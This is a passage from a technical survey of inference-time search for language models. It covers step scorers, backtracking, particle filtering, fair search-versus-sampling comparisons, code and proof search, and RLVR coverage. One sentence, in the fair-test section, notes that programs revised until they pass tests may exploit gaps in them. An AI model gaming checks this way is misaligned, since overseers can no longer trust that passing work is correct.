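Sampling more candidates didn't solve the problem. In a separate test of the first step, Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidates to 256. More problems then had at least one valid candidate, but the scorers' chance of selecting one rose only slightly, levelled off or even fell. Failures were most common when few of the candidates were valid. A faulty scorer limits best-of-*n* in the same way when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, but in stepwise search the problem arises at every step.

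The models and scorers were small, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether larger scorers or more training data would help. But the problem also occurs outside their set-up. Wei and colleagues describe a persistent gap between learned step scorers and perfect ones, and *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), another survey, notes that tree of thoughts sometimes does worse than a plain chain of thought.

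### Telling the two failures apart

A scorer can make a search fail by scoring the right path too low, so that the search discards it, or by scoring wrong text too high, so that the search follows it. Both errors often occur in the same run, because overrated text takes the places of the discarded paths, but they look different in the logs and need different fixes.

Wrongful pruning can be detected by running the search on problems with known answers and completing the discarded candidates as well as the survivors. Suppose a search keeps 8 of 64 candidates at step 7. If completions from five of the discarded candidates sometimes reach the right answer and none from the eight survivors do, the search lost the solution at that step, and no path logged afterwards is correct, whatever its score. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) suggests why rare solutions are especially vulnerable: scorers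 trained to separate good steps from bad ones penalise paths that don't quickly inspire confidence.

Running the same problems with larger and larger budgets reveals drift towards text that the scorer overrates. If the average score of the chosen answers rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the share of correct answers stays at 40%, the extra search is only finding answers that the scorer overrates. Snell and colleagues' beam search got worse on easy problems as its budget grew, and this drift seems to be the reason.

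Some warning signs don't require the right answers. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, recommend monitoring the effective sample size, which measures how many unfinished texts still have a real chance of being continued. If the texts have selection probabilities *w*ᵢ that add up to 1,

effective sample size = 1 / Σ *w*ᵢ².

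Four texts with a probability of 0.25 each have an effective sample size of 4. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective sample size is 1.06, and the search has almost committed to one text. Such commitment is reasonable near the end of a solution but suspicious near the start, when little evidence justifies it. In the experiments, larger effective sample sizes were associated with better final results. The step scorer also scored 1,000-token beginnings higher than their actual chances of success warranted.

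### Deleting and trying again

If a bad step becomes recognisable only later, the program needs a way to return to it. Botta and colleagues tested a simple form of backtracking in which the scorer checks the text after every new token. If the scorer rejects the text, the program deletes the last *B* tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable tokens, and resumes sampling. Using probable tokens keeps the text close to what the model usually produces, since unfamiliar beginnings seem to cause mistakes. After *Q* such replacements, the program continues without checks.

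One test used strings of nested brackets, such as "[()]". A small model trained from scratch had seen few square brackets, so it made mistakes when completing strings with many of them. The scorer was a single linear layer that took the model's internal activations as input. It was trained on 792 examples and was correct on 93% of new ones.

Ordinary sampling completed 33% of strings correctly from beginnings that had previously led to an error. Deleting one token once, without using the scorer, raised this to 37%, and deleting eight raised it to 79%. The cause of the error was often several tokens back, so deleting only the last token left it in place. With the trained scorer and up to four deletions of six tokens each, accuracy reached 92%. On 10,000 new strings, up to four deletions of four tokens reduced errors from 462 to 200 with untruncated sampling, and from 240 to 179 with top-*p*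 sampling.

In a more realistic task, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model, had to write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. The score was the number of distinct correct test cases divided by the 800 requested.

| Method | Distinct correct test cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 66.0% | 4.2 |
| Blockwise best-of-2 | 68.4% | 3.8 |
| Blockwise best-of-8 | 55.9% | 3.8 |
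| Backtracking, random scorer | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Backtracking, trained scorer | 71.4% | 1.1 |
| Backtracking, perfect scorer | 71.9% | 2.2 |
| Backtracking, trained scorer, 10 tokens deleted | 62.2% | 4.6 |

Every backtracking row allows four deletions, each of four tokens except in the last row. Random scores brought no improvement, so any gain has to come from the scorer rather than from rewriting alone. But backtracking's lead over ordinary sampling is only slightly larger than its standard error. The evidence is stronger at a temperature of 1.2, where sampling produces more mistakes and backtracking raised the result from 26.9% to 44.0%.

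The perfect scorer did hardly better than the trained one, so the main limit in this task was the language model. Botta and colleagues suspect that longer deletions hurt because they make the model rewrite more text, which gives it more chances to go wrong. Deleting sparingly also helped. Rejecting a text only when its estimated chance of being correct was below 10% worked better than rejecting it below 50%.

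### A random walk that can go back

Backtracking after a rejection depends on thresholds and limits that somebody has to choose. Rohatgi and colleagues built it into the sampling rule instead. Their method, VGB, treats generation as a random walk on the tree of unfinished texts, and each move either adds a step or deletes the last one. If *V* is the scorer's estimate of a text's value, the possible moves have these weights:

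weight of deleting the last step = *V*(current text),
weight of adding step *s* = P(*s* | current text) × *V*(current text + *s*).

Half the time, the program stays where it is, which ensures that the walk converges to a stable distribution. Otherwise it chooses a move with probability proportional to the move's weight. Suppose the current text has a score of 0.4 and two possible continuations, one with a probability of 0.9 and a score of 0.1, the other with a probability of 0.1 and a score of 0.8. The continuations have weights of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Deleting the last step has a weight of 0.4, so the program does this in about 70% of its moves.

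With exact values, the weights of the continuations would add up to the value of the current text, and the program would go back in half of its moves. Here they add up to only 0.17, so the score of 0.4 was too high, and the rule makes the program more likely to go back. In the late scorer example, the program moves forward 59% of the time after writing a one but only 35% of the time after writing a zero, so it can now use the delayed information.

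The weights also make finished texts appear, in the long run, in proportion to their probability under the base model times their final score. Errors in the values of unfinished texts change how fast the walk reaches these proportions, but not the proportions themselves. This holds only if the final score is exact, such as the verdict of a proof checker.

The main theorem assumes that every estimated value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the walk then needs about *H*² × (1 + ε)⁴ moves to come close to the right distribution. It may stop at an unfinished text, and the chance of a finished one is only guaranteed to be about 1/*H*, so getting a finished text takes about *H*³ moves in total. A modified version would need only about *H*².

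For the 20-step solution, *H*³ is 8,000, so with ten drafts per move the search needs about 80,000 drafts. With a perfect step scorer it would need 200, and best-of-*n* would need 10²⁰ complete solutions. For a 500-token text with a choice at every token, *H*³ is 125 million, so the method is hardly practical at that length without the improvement.

The assumption is also demanding. If success is all-or-nothing, the scorer has to recognise every dead end, because any positive score for a text that can't succeed is too high by an infinite factor. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for scorers whose errors are small when averaged over the beginnings of successful outputs. They also show that small average errors on the base model's own outputs aren't enough for any efficient method. This is a serious problem for rare text, because a scorer can predict ordinary outputs almost perfectly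 and still be wrong about the few paths that succeed.

In the experiment with the letters a, b and c, VGB's outputs stayed closer to the target distribution than those from step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with length. VGB also found correct answers faster in a task designed to delay the trained scorer's feedback. With bracket strings, no setting of blockwise best-of-*n* or blockwise redrafting beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

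The results with pretrained models were more modest. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. The two methods were about equal in the types of objects used and in the share of distinct test cases. When the same model wrote sentences without the letter "e", a judging model rated VGB's sentences more coherent. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits mostly require extra computation. The experiments also used short texts and measured how closely the output matched the target distribution, so they don't show that VGB can find a solution with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁰.

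### Sampling in proportion to the score

Another remedy is to rely less on small differences between scores. Instead of keeping the eight best candidates, Yu and colleagues chose candidates at random, weighted by the softmax of their scores. At a temperature of 1, this raised the chance of keeping a valid candidate by 5.4 percentage points on MATH and by 10.3 points on unseen level-5 problems. A temperature of 10 worked slightly better. If scores lie between 0 and 1, that temperature makes the best candidate at most 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as the worst, so choosing almost uniformly at random worked better than following the scorer's ranking. These gains are for single selection steps, and the experiment didn't measure how many more problems a complete search would solve.

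*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses random selection throughout, in a method called particle filtering. The program keeps *N* unfinished texts, called particles, and extends each by one step. It then draws *N* of these with replacement, again using softmax weights, so high-scoring texts tend to be copied and low-scoring ones to disappear. If four texts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, their chances of being picked on each draw are about 34%, 31%, 19% and 15%. Beam search with a beam of 2 would always drop the text at 0.1, while particle filtering keeps at least one copy of it about half the time.

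The comparison of methods used 500 MATH problems, a budget of 64 generations and the same 7-billion-parameter scorer. One method ran several beam searches side by side, which an earlier report had found better than one large beam at budgets above 16. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | One greedy answer | Best-of-*n* | Parallel beam searches | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
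| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

For the two Llama models, the gains over beam search are too large to be likely due to chance. The 8-billion-parameter model needed only 8 particles to match parallel beam searches with a budget of 128.

But random selection also reduces the search's reach. If scores between 0 and 1 go straight into the softmax, a text gets at most *e*, or about 2.7, copies on average at each step. Over 20 steps, selection can make an output at most *N* × e²⁰ times as probable, which is about 3 × 10¹⁰ for 64 particles. Even with a perfect scorer, the search would still almost never find a solution with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Sharper weights would extend the reach but also make the search more sensitive to scoring errors again.

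Giannone and colleagues found that even with this softer selection, overconfident early scores can fill the set with copies of a few texts too soon. Their version flattens the selection probabilities during the first half of the search whenever the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles. It can also draft one further step from each text and include that step's score in the weight.

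On 128 MATH problems, this flattening raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 60.2% with ordinary particle filtering to 66.4%, compared with 62.5% for beam search. For the 7-billion-parameter model, flattening added only 0.8 points. With so few problems, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so these differences are uncertain. Giannone and colleagues report larger gains on harder competition problems, whose solutions have many more steps.

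Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, derive how accurate the scorer must be for particle methods to work. They measure its Bellman error, which is how far the score of an unfinished text is from the average score of its continuations after one more step. If this error is at most about 1/*T* for a text with *T* steps, the computation needed for particle filtering grows only as *T*². Errors of that size compound to a factor of at most (1 + 1/*T*)ᵀ, which is less than *e*. By contrast, an error of 10% at every step could compound to a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 steps.

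The bound on computation also contains the sixth power of the largest factor by which the score can change in one step, so a tenfold change contributes a factor of a million. Zhu and Lu show that following a single path with an imperfect scorer can't approximate the target distribution arbitrarily well unless a further procedure corrects for the scorer's errors by accepting or rejecting the results. They also prove that if the Bellman error doesn't shrink as texts get longer, some tasks require computation that grows exponentially with the number of steps, whatever method is used.

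## Whether search finds what sampling would not

In principle, a search can find a solution that the base model would write once in 10²⁰ attempts, as long as the model proposes each step often enough and the scorer picks it out. People disagree about whether real searches do this or only return better versions of what the model would have written anyway.

### Typical steps and unusual combinations

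In a blog post, Goedecke sets out the sceptics' argument that a language model can at best reshuffle ideas people have already had, because it estimates the most likely next token from its training data. A forum post, *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, claims more broadly that any neural network's output recombines its inputs and never lies outside their span. This limit would also apply to a search, because it can only choose among the model's proposals.

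Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, makes the related complaint that in discovery and art, people want the most interesting result, which is seldom the most likely one (Fortune, 2025). He says that inventing a game like Go is harder than mastering its rules. By that standard, even AlphaGo's brilliant move 37 was a lesser achievement, because it solved a problem that someone else had posed.

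Other work looks for originality in how ideas are combined. Varshney (2025) treats combining ideas as a distinct creative ability and judges the results by novelty and usefulness, not against a fixed right answer. Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* proposes a background loop that keeps drawing random pairs of concepts. One model looks for non-obvious links between the two concepts, and another judges the results. With 100,000 concepts there are about 5 billion pairs, and nobody has written about most of them. If one pair in a million is useful, there are 5,000 useful pairs, but a judging model that wrongly accepts one useless pair in a thousand would also accept about 5 million useless ones.

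Luo, King and colleagues argue in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* that language models hold a large share of the world's knowledge but return conventional results because common decoding methods suit questions with one correct answer.

The argument from recombination proves less than it seems to, because every English text, including every proof that nobody has found yet, is a recombination of familiar tokens. The probability of the least likely step limits a search. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether new ideas consist of several fairly plausible steps or require one that the model almost never proposes. Wolf raises a separate objection about good questions. A search needs a defined success event before it starts, and nobody has a reliable way to check whether a question is good, so results on proofs and programs can't answer his objection.

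Asking models for new research ideas hasn't settled whether search finds what sampling would not. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) cites several studies in which such ideas tended to rephrase existing ones, but notes that the ratings are subjective and that originality is hard to establish for a model trained on the whole internet. Gwern's essay starts from the observation that language models had not yet produced a genuine breakthrough. GPT-6 Astra has since resolved open Erdős conjectures, which weakens that premise. However, each of Astra's attempts already involved its own search, so its successes don't separate the effect of search from that of sampling.

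### What a fair test requires

A comparison of search and sampling should give both the same number of tokens, counting discarded drafts and any text generated to rate them. Wei and colleagues call for standard reporting of compute, because studies are hard to compare without it. In *TreeCoder* (2025), for example, Monte Carlo tree search ranked near the top among several decoding methods for code, but it also expanded more nodes.

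Whether search beats sampling can depend on how many samples the baseline draws. *StarOR* (2026) measured best-of-*n* on problems that a model has to turn into optimisation programs. Accuracy rose from 12.45% with 2 samples to 20.28% with 8, 21.89% with 16 and 24.90% with 32, while token use rose from 8,600 to 141,800. A search that scored 21% would beat best-of-8 but not best-of-16.

Giving tree search and sampling the same number of attempts isn't enough to show that search finds what sampling would not. *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (2025) gave each method three attempts per problem on 100 problems. Tree search solved 82 and one-shot generation solved 78, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The full search also used 64,584 tokens on average. A variant that searched on only some of the problems and reused its best example on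 the rest used 19,595 and earned almost the same reward.

A large sampling control puts an upper limit on how often sampling succeeds. Suppose a search uses 200,000 tokens per run and solves a problem in 30 of 100 runs. If a complete answer takes 500 tokens, sampling can produce 400 answers with the tokens from one run and 40,000 with the tokens from all 100. If all 40,000 are wrong, the 3/*n* rule puts the success rate of a single draw below 0.0075%, and the chance of a success among 400 draws below 3%. The search is then at least ten times as likely to solve the problem with the same number of tokens. But the control cannot distinguish a true success rate of 10⁻⁵, at which 100,000 draws would probably contain a solution, from one of 10⁻²⁰.

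The solution itself can help narrow this down. The tester has the base model redraft each step of the solution 100 times, starting from the steps before it, and counts how many drafts make the same move, even if the wording differs. If each of 20 steps recurs in about 10 of the 100 drafts, the model takes this route with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. That is a lower bound on the probability of success, since other routes may reach the same result. The surprisal of the exact string is easier to calculate, but much of it reflects length and wording.

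If the scorer can make mistakes, the final check has to be independent of the search, because a program revised until it passes certain tests may exploit gaps in them. *ReMCTS* (2026), a tree search for code, uses hidden tests to judge the final program, and in one setting it gives the search no explicit tests. It also includes a best-of-32 control on some tasks. An independent check matters less when the scorer is a proof checker, because its verdicts are reliable.

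Finally, the comparison has to allow for rewording. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) describes a code tree that had forked 5,745 times by the time it held 851 complete programs. Most of the growth came from line breaks, spaces and comments. One program had 57 lines and another had 168, but without comments both were the same 47 lines.

*GraphAHA* (2026) puts programs into a standard form before comparing them. Across two models and two benchmarks, repeats made up 2.0% to 17.8% of the programs from best-of-*n* and 7.2% to 25.0% of those from a tree search called AB-MCTS. The tree search produced at least one repeat in 88.7% of runs, compared with 41.8% for best-of-*n*. Some of its repeats came from attempted repairs that left the program unchanged, and others from different branches that arrived at the same program. A tree search can therefore produce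 fewer distinct programs than it has nodes.

### Code: more samples or more varied ones

*Scattered Forest Search* (2025) compared several methods using GPT-3.5 Turbo, each limited to ten programs per problem. Every method used six tests written by the model to help choose which program to submit. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the submitted program was correct, and the percentage for which any of the ten was. For HumanEval and MBPP, the submitted programs had to pass a stricter set of tests.

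| Benchmark | Submitted: tree search | Submitted: best-of-*n* | Any of ten: tree search | Any of ten: best-of-*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 59.8 | 65.2 | 76.9 | 75.6 |
| MBPP | 65.4 | 64.4 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| Leetcode | 31.7 | 33.3 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| APPS | 18.0 | 19.5 | 21.5 | 23.0 |
| CodeContests | 2.42 | 1.82 | 2.42 | 3.03 |

Best-of-*n* submitted more correct programs on three of the five benchmarks, but several of the gaps are small. On APPS, the difference is three problems out of 200. The two methods found correct programs about equally often, so best-of-*n*'s lead on HumanEval probably comes from choosing better among its programs. The experiment also doesn't test selection along a sequence, because each node in this tree is a complete program and each branch is a revision of it.

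The paper's proposed method did better than both. It prompts the model for different directions of improvement, starts from several different programs and shares lessons between branches. At least one of its ten programs was correct for 89.0% of HumanEval problems and 32.5% of APPS problems. On HumanEval, the other methods levelled off and didn't catch up even when given larger budgets.

Much of this gain may come from variety alone. In a separate test without tree search, ten programs drawn from the same prompt included a correct one for 75.0% of HumanEval problems. Giving each program a different instruction about coding style raised this to 88.1%, and even nonsense text unrelated to programming raised it to 81.9%. A sampling control that uses one fixed prompt can therefore understate what sampling could find.

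In *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) suspected that repeated samples lack variety because they mostly change details of the same wrong idea. They gave GPT-4o-mini short summaries of programs known to be correct, and found that even a ten-token summary made it considerably more likely to solve the problem. They also had the model write five ideas for each of 75 problems that it solved only some of the time, and then 25 programs for each idea. Programs based on the same idea tended to be either nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Finding the right idea is usually the improbable step, and writing the code that follows is comparatively easy.

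PlanSearch varies the ideas for solving a problem. The model first writes three to six observations about the problem, such as a suggestion to use binary search. PlanSearch then forms every subset of up to two observations. Four observations give 11 subsets: the empty one, four single observations and six pairs. The model derives further observations from each subset, and PlanSearch combines these in the same way. The model turns each combination into a strategy, writes an alternative that assumes the strategy is wrong, and converts both into code. This usually yields 300 to 400 programs per problem.

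The table shows results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. The problems date from May to September 2024, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. A problem counts as solved if any of the programs passes all its tests.

| Model | One sample | 200 samples | 200 PlanSearch programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
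| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

PlanSearch uses about 1,428 tokens per program and ordinary sampling uses 244, so comparing equal numbers of programs favours PlanSearch. When the two were compared at equal token counts, PlanSearch moved ahead at about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for 7 of its programs or 41 ordinary samples. The sampling curves stop at 200 samples, or about 49,000 tokens, while 200 PlanSearch programs take about 286,000. The equal-token comparison therefore covers only about the first 34 PlanSearch programs.

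If 200 samples didn't solve a problem, the success rate per sample is probably below 1.5%. A few thousand samples might solve some of these problems. PlanSearch also doesn't score steps, and it discards nothing before the programs are complete. Its results support the view that useful novelty lies in combinations, but they don't show that selection at every step multiplies what search can reach.

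Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether pairs of programs use similar ideas, and measured variety as the share of pairs that don't. Methods and models with more variety had larger relative gains from drawing 200 programs instead of one. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because PlanSearch often lowers the success rate of a single program, so its relative gain is measured from a smaller base.

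The last row of the table shows that PlanSearch added only half a point to the result of OpenAI's o1-mini with 200 samples. There was little room for improvement, but o1-mini also reasons at length before it answers, and a model that already explores alternatives within one output may benefit less from external search.

### Formal proofs

Proofs in a language such as Lean suit the test because the final check is reliable and the text divides naturally into lines. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared whole-proof sampling with tree search on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a collection of mostly competition mathematics. When a proof fails, their search keeps the part before the first error and has the model continue from there. A failed proof earns no reward, so they also rewarded the search for reaching new proof states.

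With 102,400 samples per problem, whole-proof sampling solved 60.2% of the problems and tree search solved 62.7%, a difference of six problems. Doubling the search's budget raised its solve rate to 63.5%. Any problem that only tree search solved probably has a success rate below 1 in 30,000 per sampled whole proof. These problems are some of the better evidence that search can find what sampling misses, but there are few of them. The reward for new states encourages exploration but does not measure which states are closer to a proof, so the search lacked the informative values that the large theoretical gains depend on.

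The table compares this study with the others on three of the conditions for a fair test.

| Study | Cost matched by | Sampling control per problem | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, Game of 24 | Tree nodes, without ratings | 100 | Exact arithmetic |
| Snell and colleagues | Number of drafts | Up to 256 | Answer key |
| *Scattered Forest Search* | Number of programs; tokens on HumanEval | 10 in the main comparison | Hidden tests |
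| Wang and colleagues | Number of programs; tokens in a separate comparison | 200 | Full set of tests |
| Xin and colleagues | Number of samples | 102,400 | Lean |

None of the five studies reports how improbable the solutions were under the base model. The two code studies come closest to accounting for solutions that differ only in wording, since both measure how similar the programs are.

### Programs that improve over generations

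Program evolution applies selection to complete programs. The system keeps a collection of scored programs, puts some of the best into a prompt, and has a language model write a new version. It then runs the new program, records its score and repeats. Suppose a good solution takes 20 successive improvements, and the model makes each one with a probability of 0.01 when it sees the current best program. If the system tests every draft and keeps each improvement, it needs about 2,000 drafts. A chain of 20 untested revisions would make all 20 improvements with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰.

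That figure isn't the base model's probability of writing the final program, though, because the model could write that program without first writing the intermediate versions. If the program is short, the model might write it directly from the original prompt much more often than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. The right control is to prompt the model many times with the original program and never show it the improved ones.

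FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used evolutionary search to look for large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid, with three possible values per coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues report that it found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Anyone can check such a set mechanically. Nobody had published one that large, so the system can't have copied it.

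Its successor AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, also ran a control that always started from the same initial program. It did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and on a problem about packing spheres. This is direct evidence that accumulated selection helps, although it doesn't show how many plain samples would have matched the result.

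Both systems rely on scores that rise gradually. A cap set of 490 points is better than one of 480, even though neither is a record, so the program can build on the better version. An unfinished proof seldom has such a score.

### Training changes the yardstick

Many recent models have gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. If this raises the success rate on some problem from 0.001 to 0.5, a solution that used to take about 1,000 draws takes about two. Search then adds almost nothing to sampling from the trained model, even though the solution is still improbable under the original model. A claim that a search found something improbable therefore needs to specify which model assigned it a low probability.

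Training and search can also reinforce each other. After training, a model may readily propose a step that it could previously reach only through search, and the next search can start from there. How far this can go depends on whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using the ones it has.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after training by coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one of *k* draws. According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard RLVR often improved single-draw results but did not increase coverage at large *k*, and sometimes reduced it. On this reading, training mostly moves probability towards solutions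 the base model could already sample.

A small example shows how coverage can fall. Suppose strategy A always solves nine problems out of ten and strategy B always solves the tenth, and the model tries A 70% of the time and B 30%. One draw solves 66% of the problems on average, and ten draws solve 99.7%. If training shifts the model to A 99% of the time, one draw solves 89%, but ten draws solve only 91%, because B has become rare. The trained model can still produce B, but it would need many more draws to do so reliably, and with 500 it would again solve nearly everything.

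*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this trade-off. It models training as an exponential reweighting of strategies that different problems share. Once the strategies specialise, every update that raises the average single-sample success rate must lower the success rate on some problem. If the success rate falls on the hardest problems, the base model overtakes the trained one at large *k*. The theorem depends on this model of training, in which no new strategies appear.

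*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the damage by sorting problems by how well the original model does on them. The problems at risk are those the model rarely solves, since it has little to lose on those it can't solve at all. Repeated sampling is also most useful on these rarely solved problems. The paper's remedy aims to preserve these rare solutions during training and doesn't claim to discover new ones.

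Hard problems also give standard training little to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training samples attempts in groups of eight, only about one group in 125,000 contains a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* attributes Yue and colleagues' result largely to this lack of signal, and argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its original limit. If training on easier problems first makes the necessary steps more common, successes on harder ones can become frequent enough to learn from.

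Some results favour this more optimistic view. *AuXSpec* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended coverage most where the starting model was weak. It also reports results for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. With up to 256 draws for each of about 300 problems, the model solved 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version had missed, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved.

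The comparison doesn't show that sampling could never solve those 33 problems. If all 256 draws fail on a problem, the success rate per draw is probably below 1.2%, which could mean one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The gap between the two versions also narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 draws, although the trained model was by then close to the maximum. Both versions sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-*p* truncation at 0.95, settings that suppress rare text. The starting model had already been fine-tuned for the task, so the result is weak evidence about the original pretrained model.

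### Tree search during training

If plain sampling seldom finds solutions to hard problems, a tree search could supply them as training examples. *DeepSearch* tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already completed 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The search generates eight continuations at a time and compares unfinished solutions across the whole tree to decide which to extend. If it finds a correct solution, the model trains on that path. Otherwise, training lowers the probability of the wrong answer in which the model was most confident.

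After 50 further training steps with tree search, which took 330 GPU hours, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 61.70% to 62.95%. Continuing the ordinary training reached at most 62.08%, and 1,875 further training steps, which took 1,883 GPU hours, ended at 62.02%. The simplest version of tree search lowered accuracy to 60.27%. Changing how the program assigns credit to steps raised it to 62.32%, and a new rule for choosing where to search raised it to 62.95%.

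In a test on about 1,200 very hard problems, a search that compared unfinished solutions across the tree solved 17.5% of them, while an ordinary UCT search solved 9% with slightly more iterations. These rates are calculated from average scores of −0.65 and −0.82, where a correct solution scored +1 and any other scored −1. This result does not compare search with plain sampling for the same number of tokens.

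By the fifth round of training, the program had stored solutions to 2,894 problems that the model was failing when the search solved them. But the model counted as failing a problem if it got just four direct attempts wrong. It would do that 41% of the time on a problem that it solves in 20% of attempts, so many of the stored solutions may have been easy to find with a few more samples. The accuracy figures are for single answers, averaged over 32 samples per problem, so they can't establish whether the trained model solves problems that its predecessor would have missed in thousands of samples.
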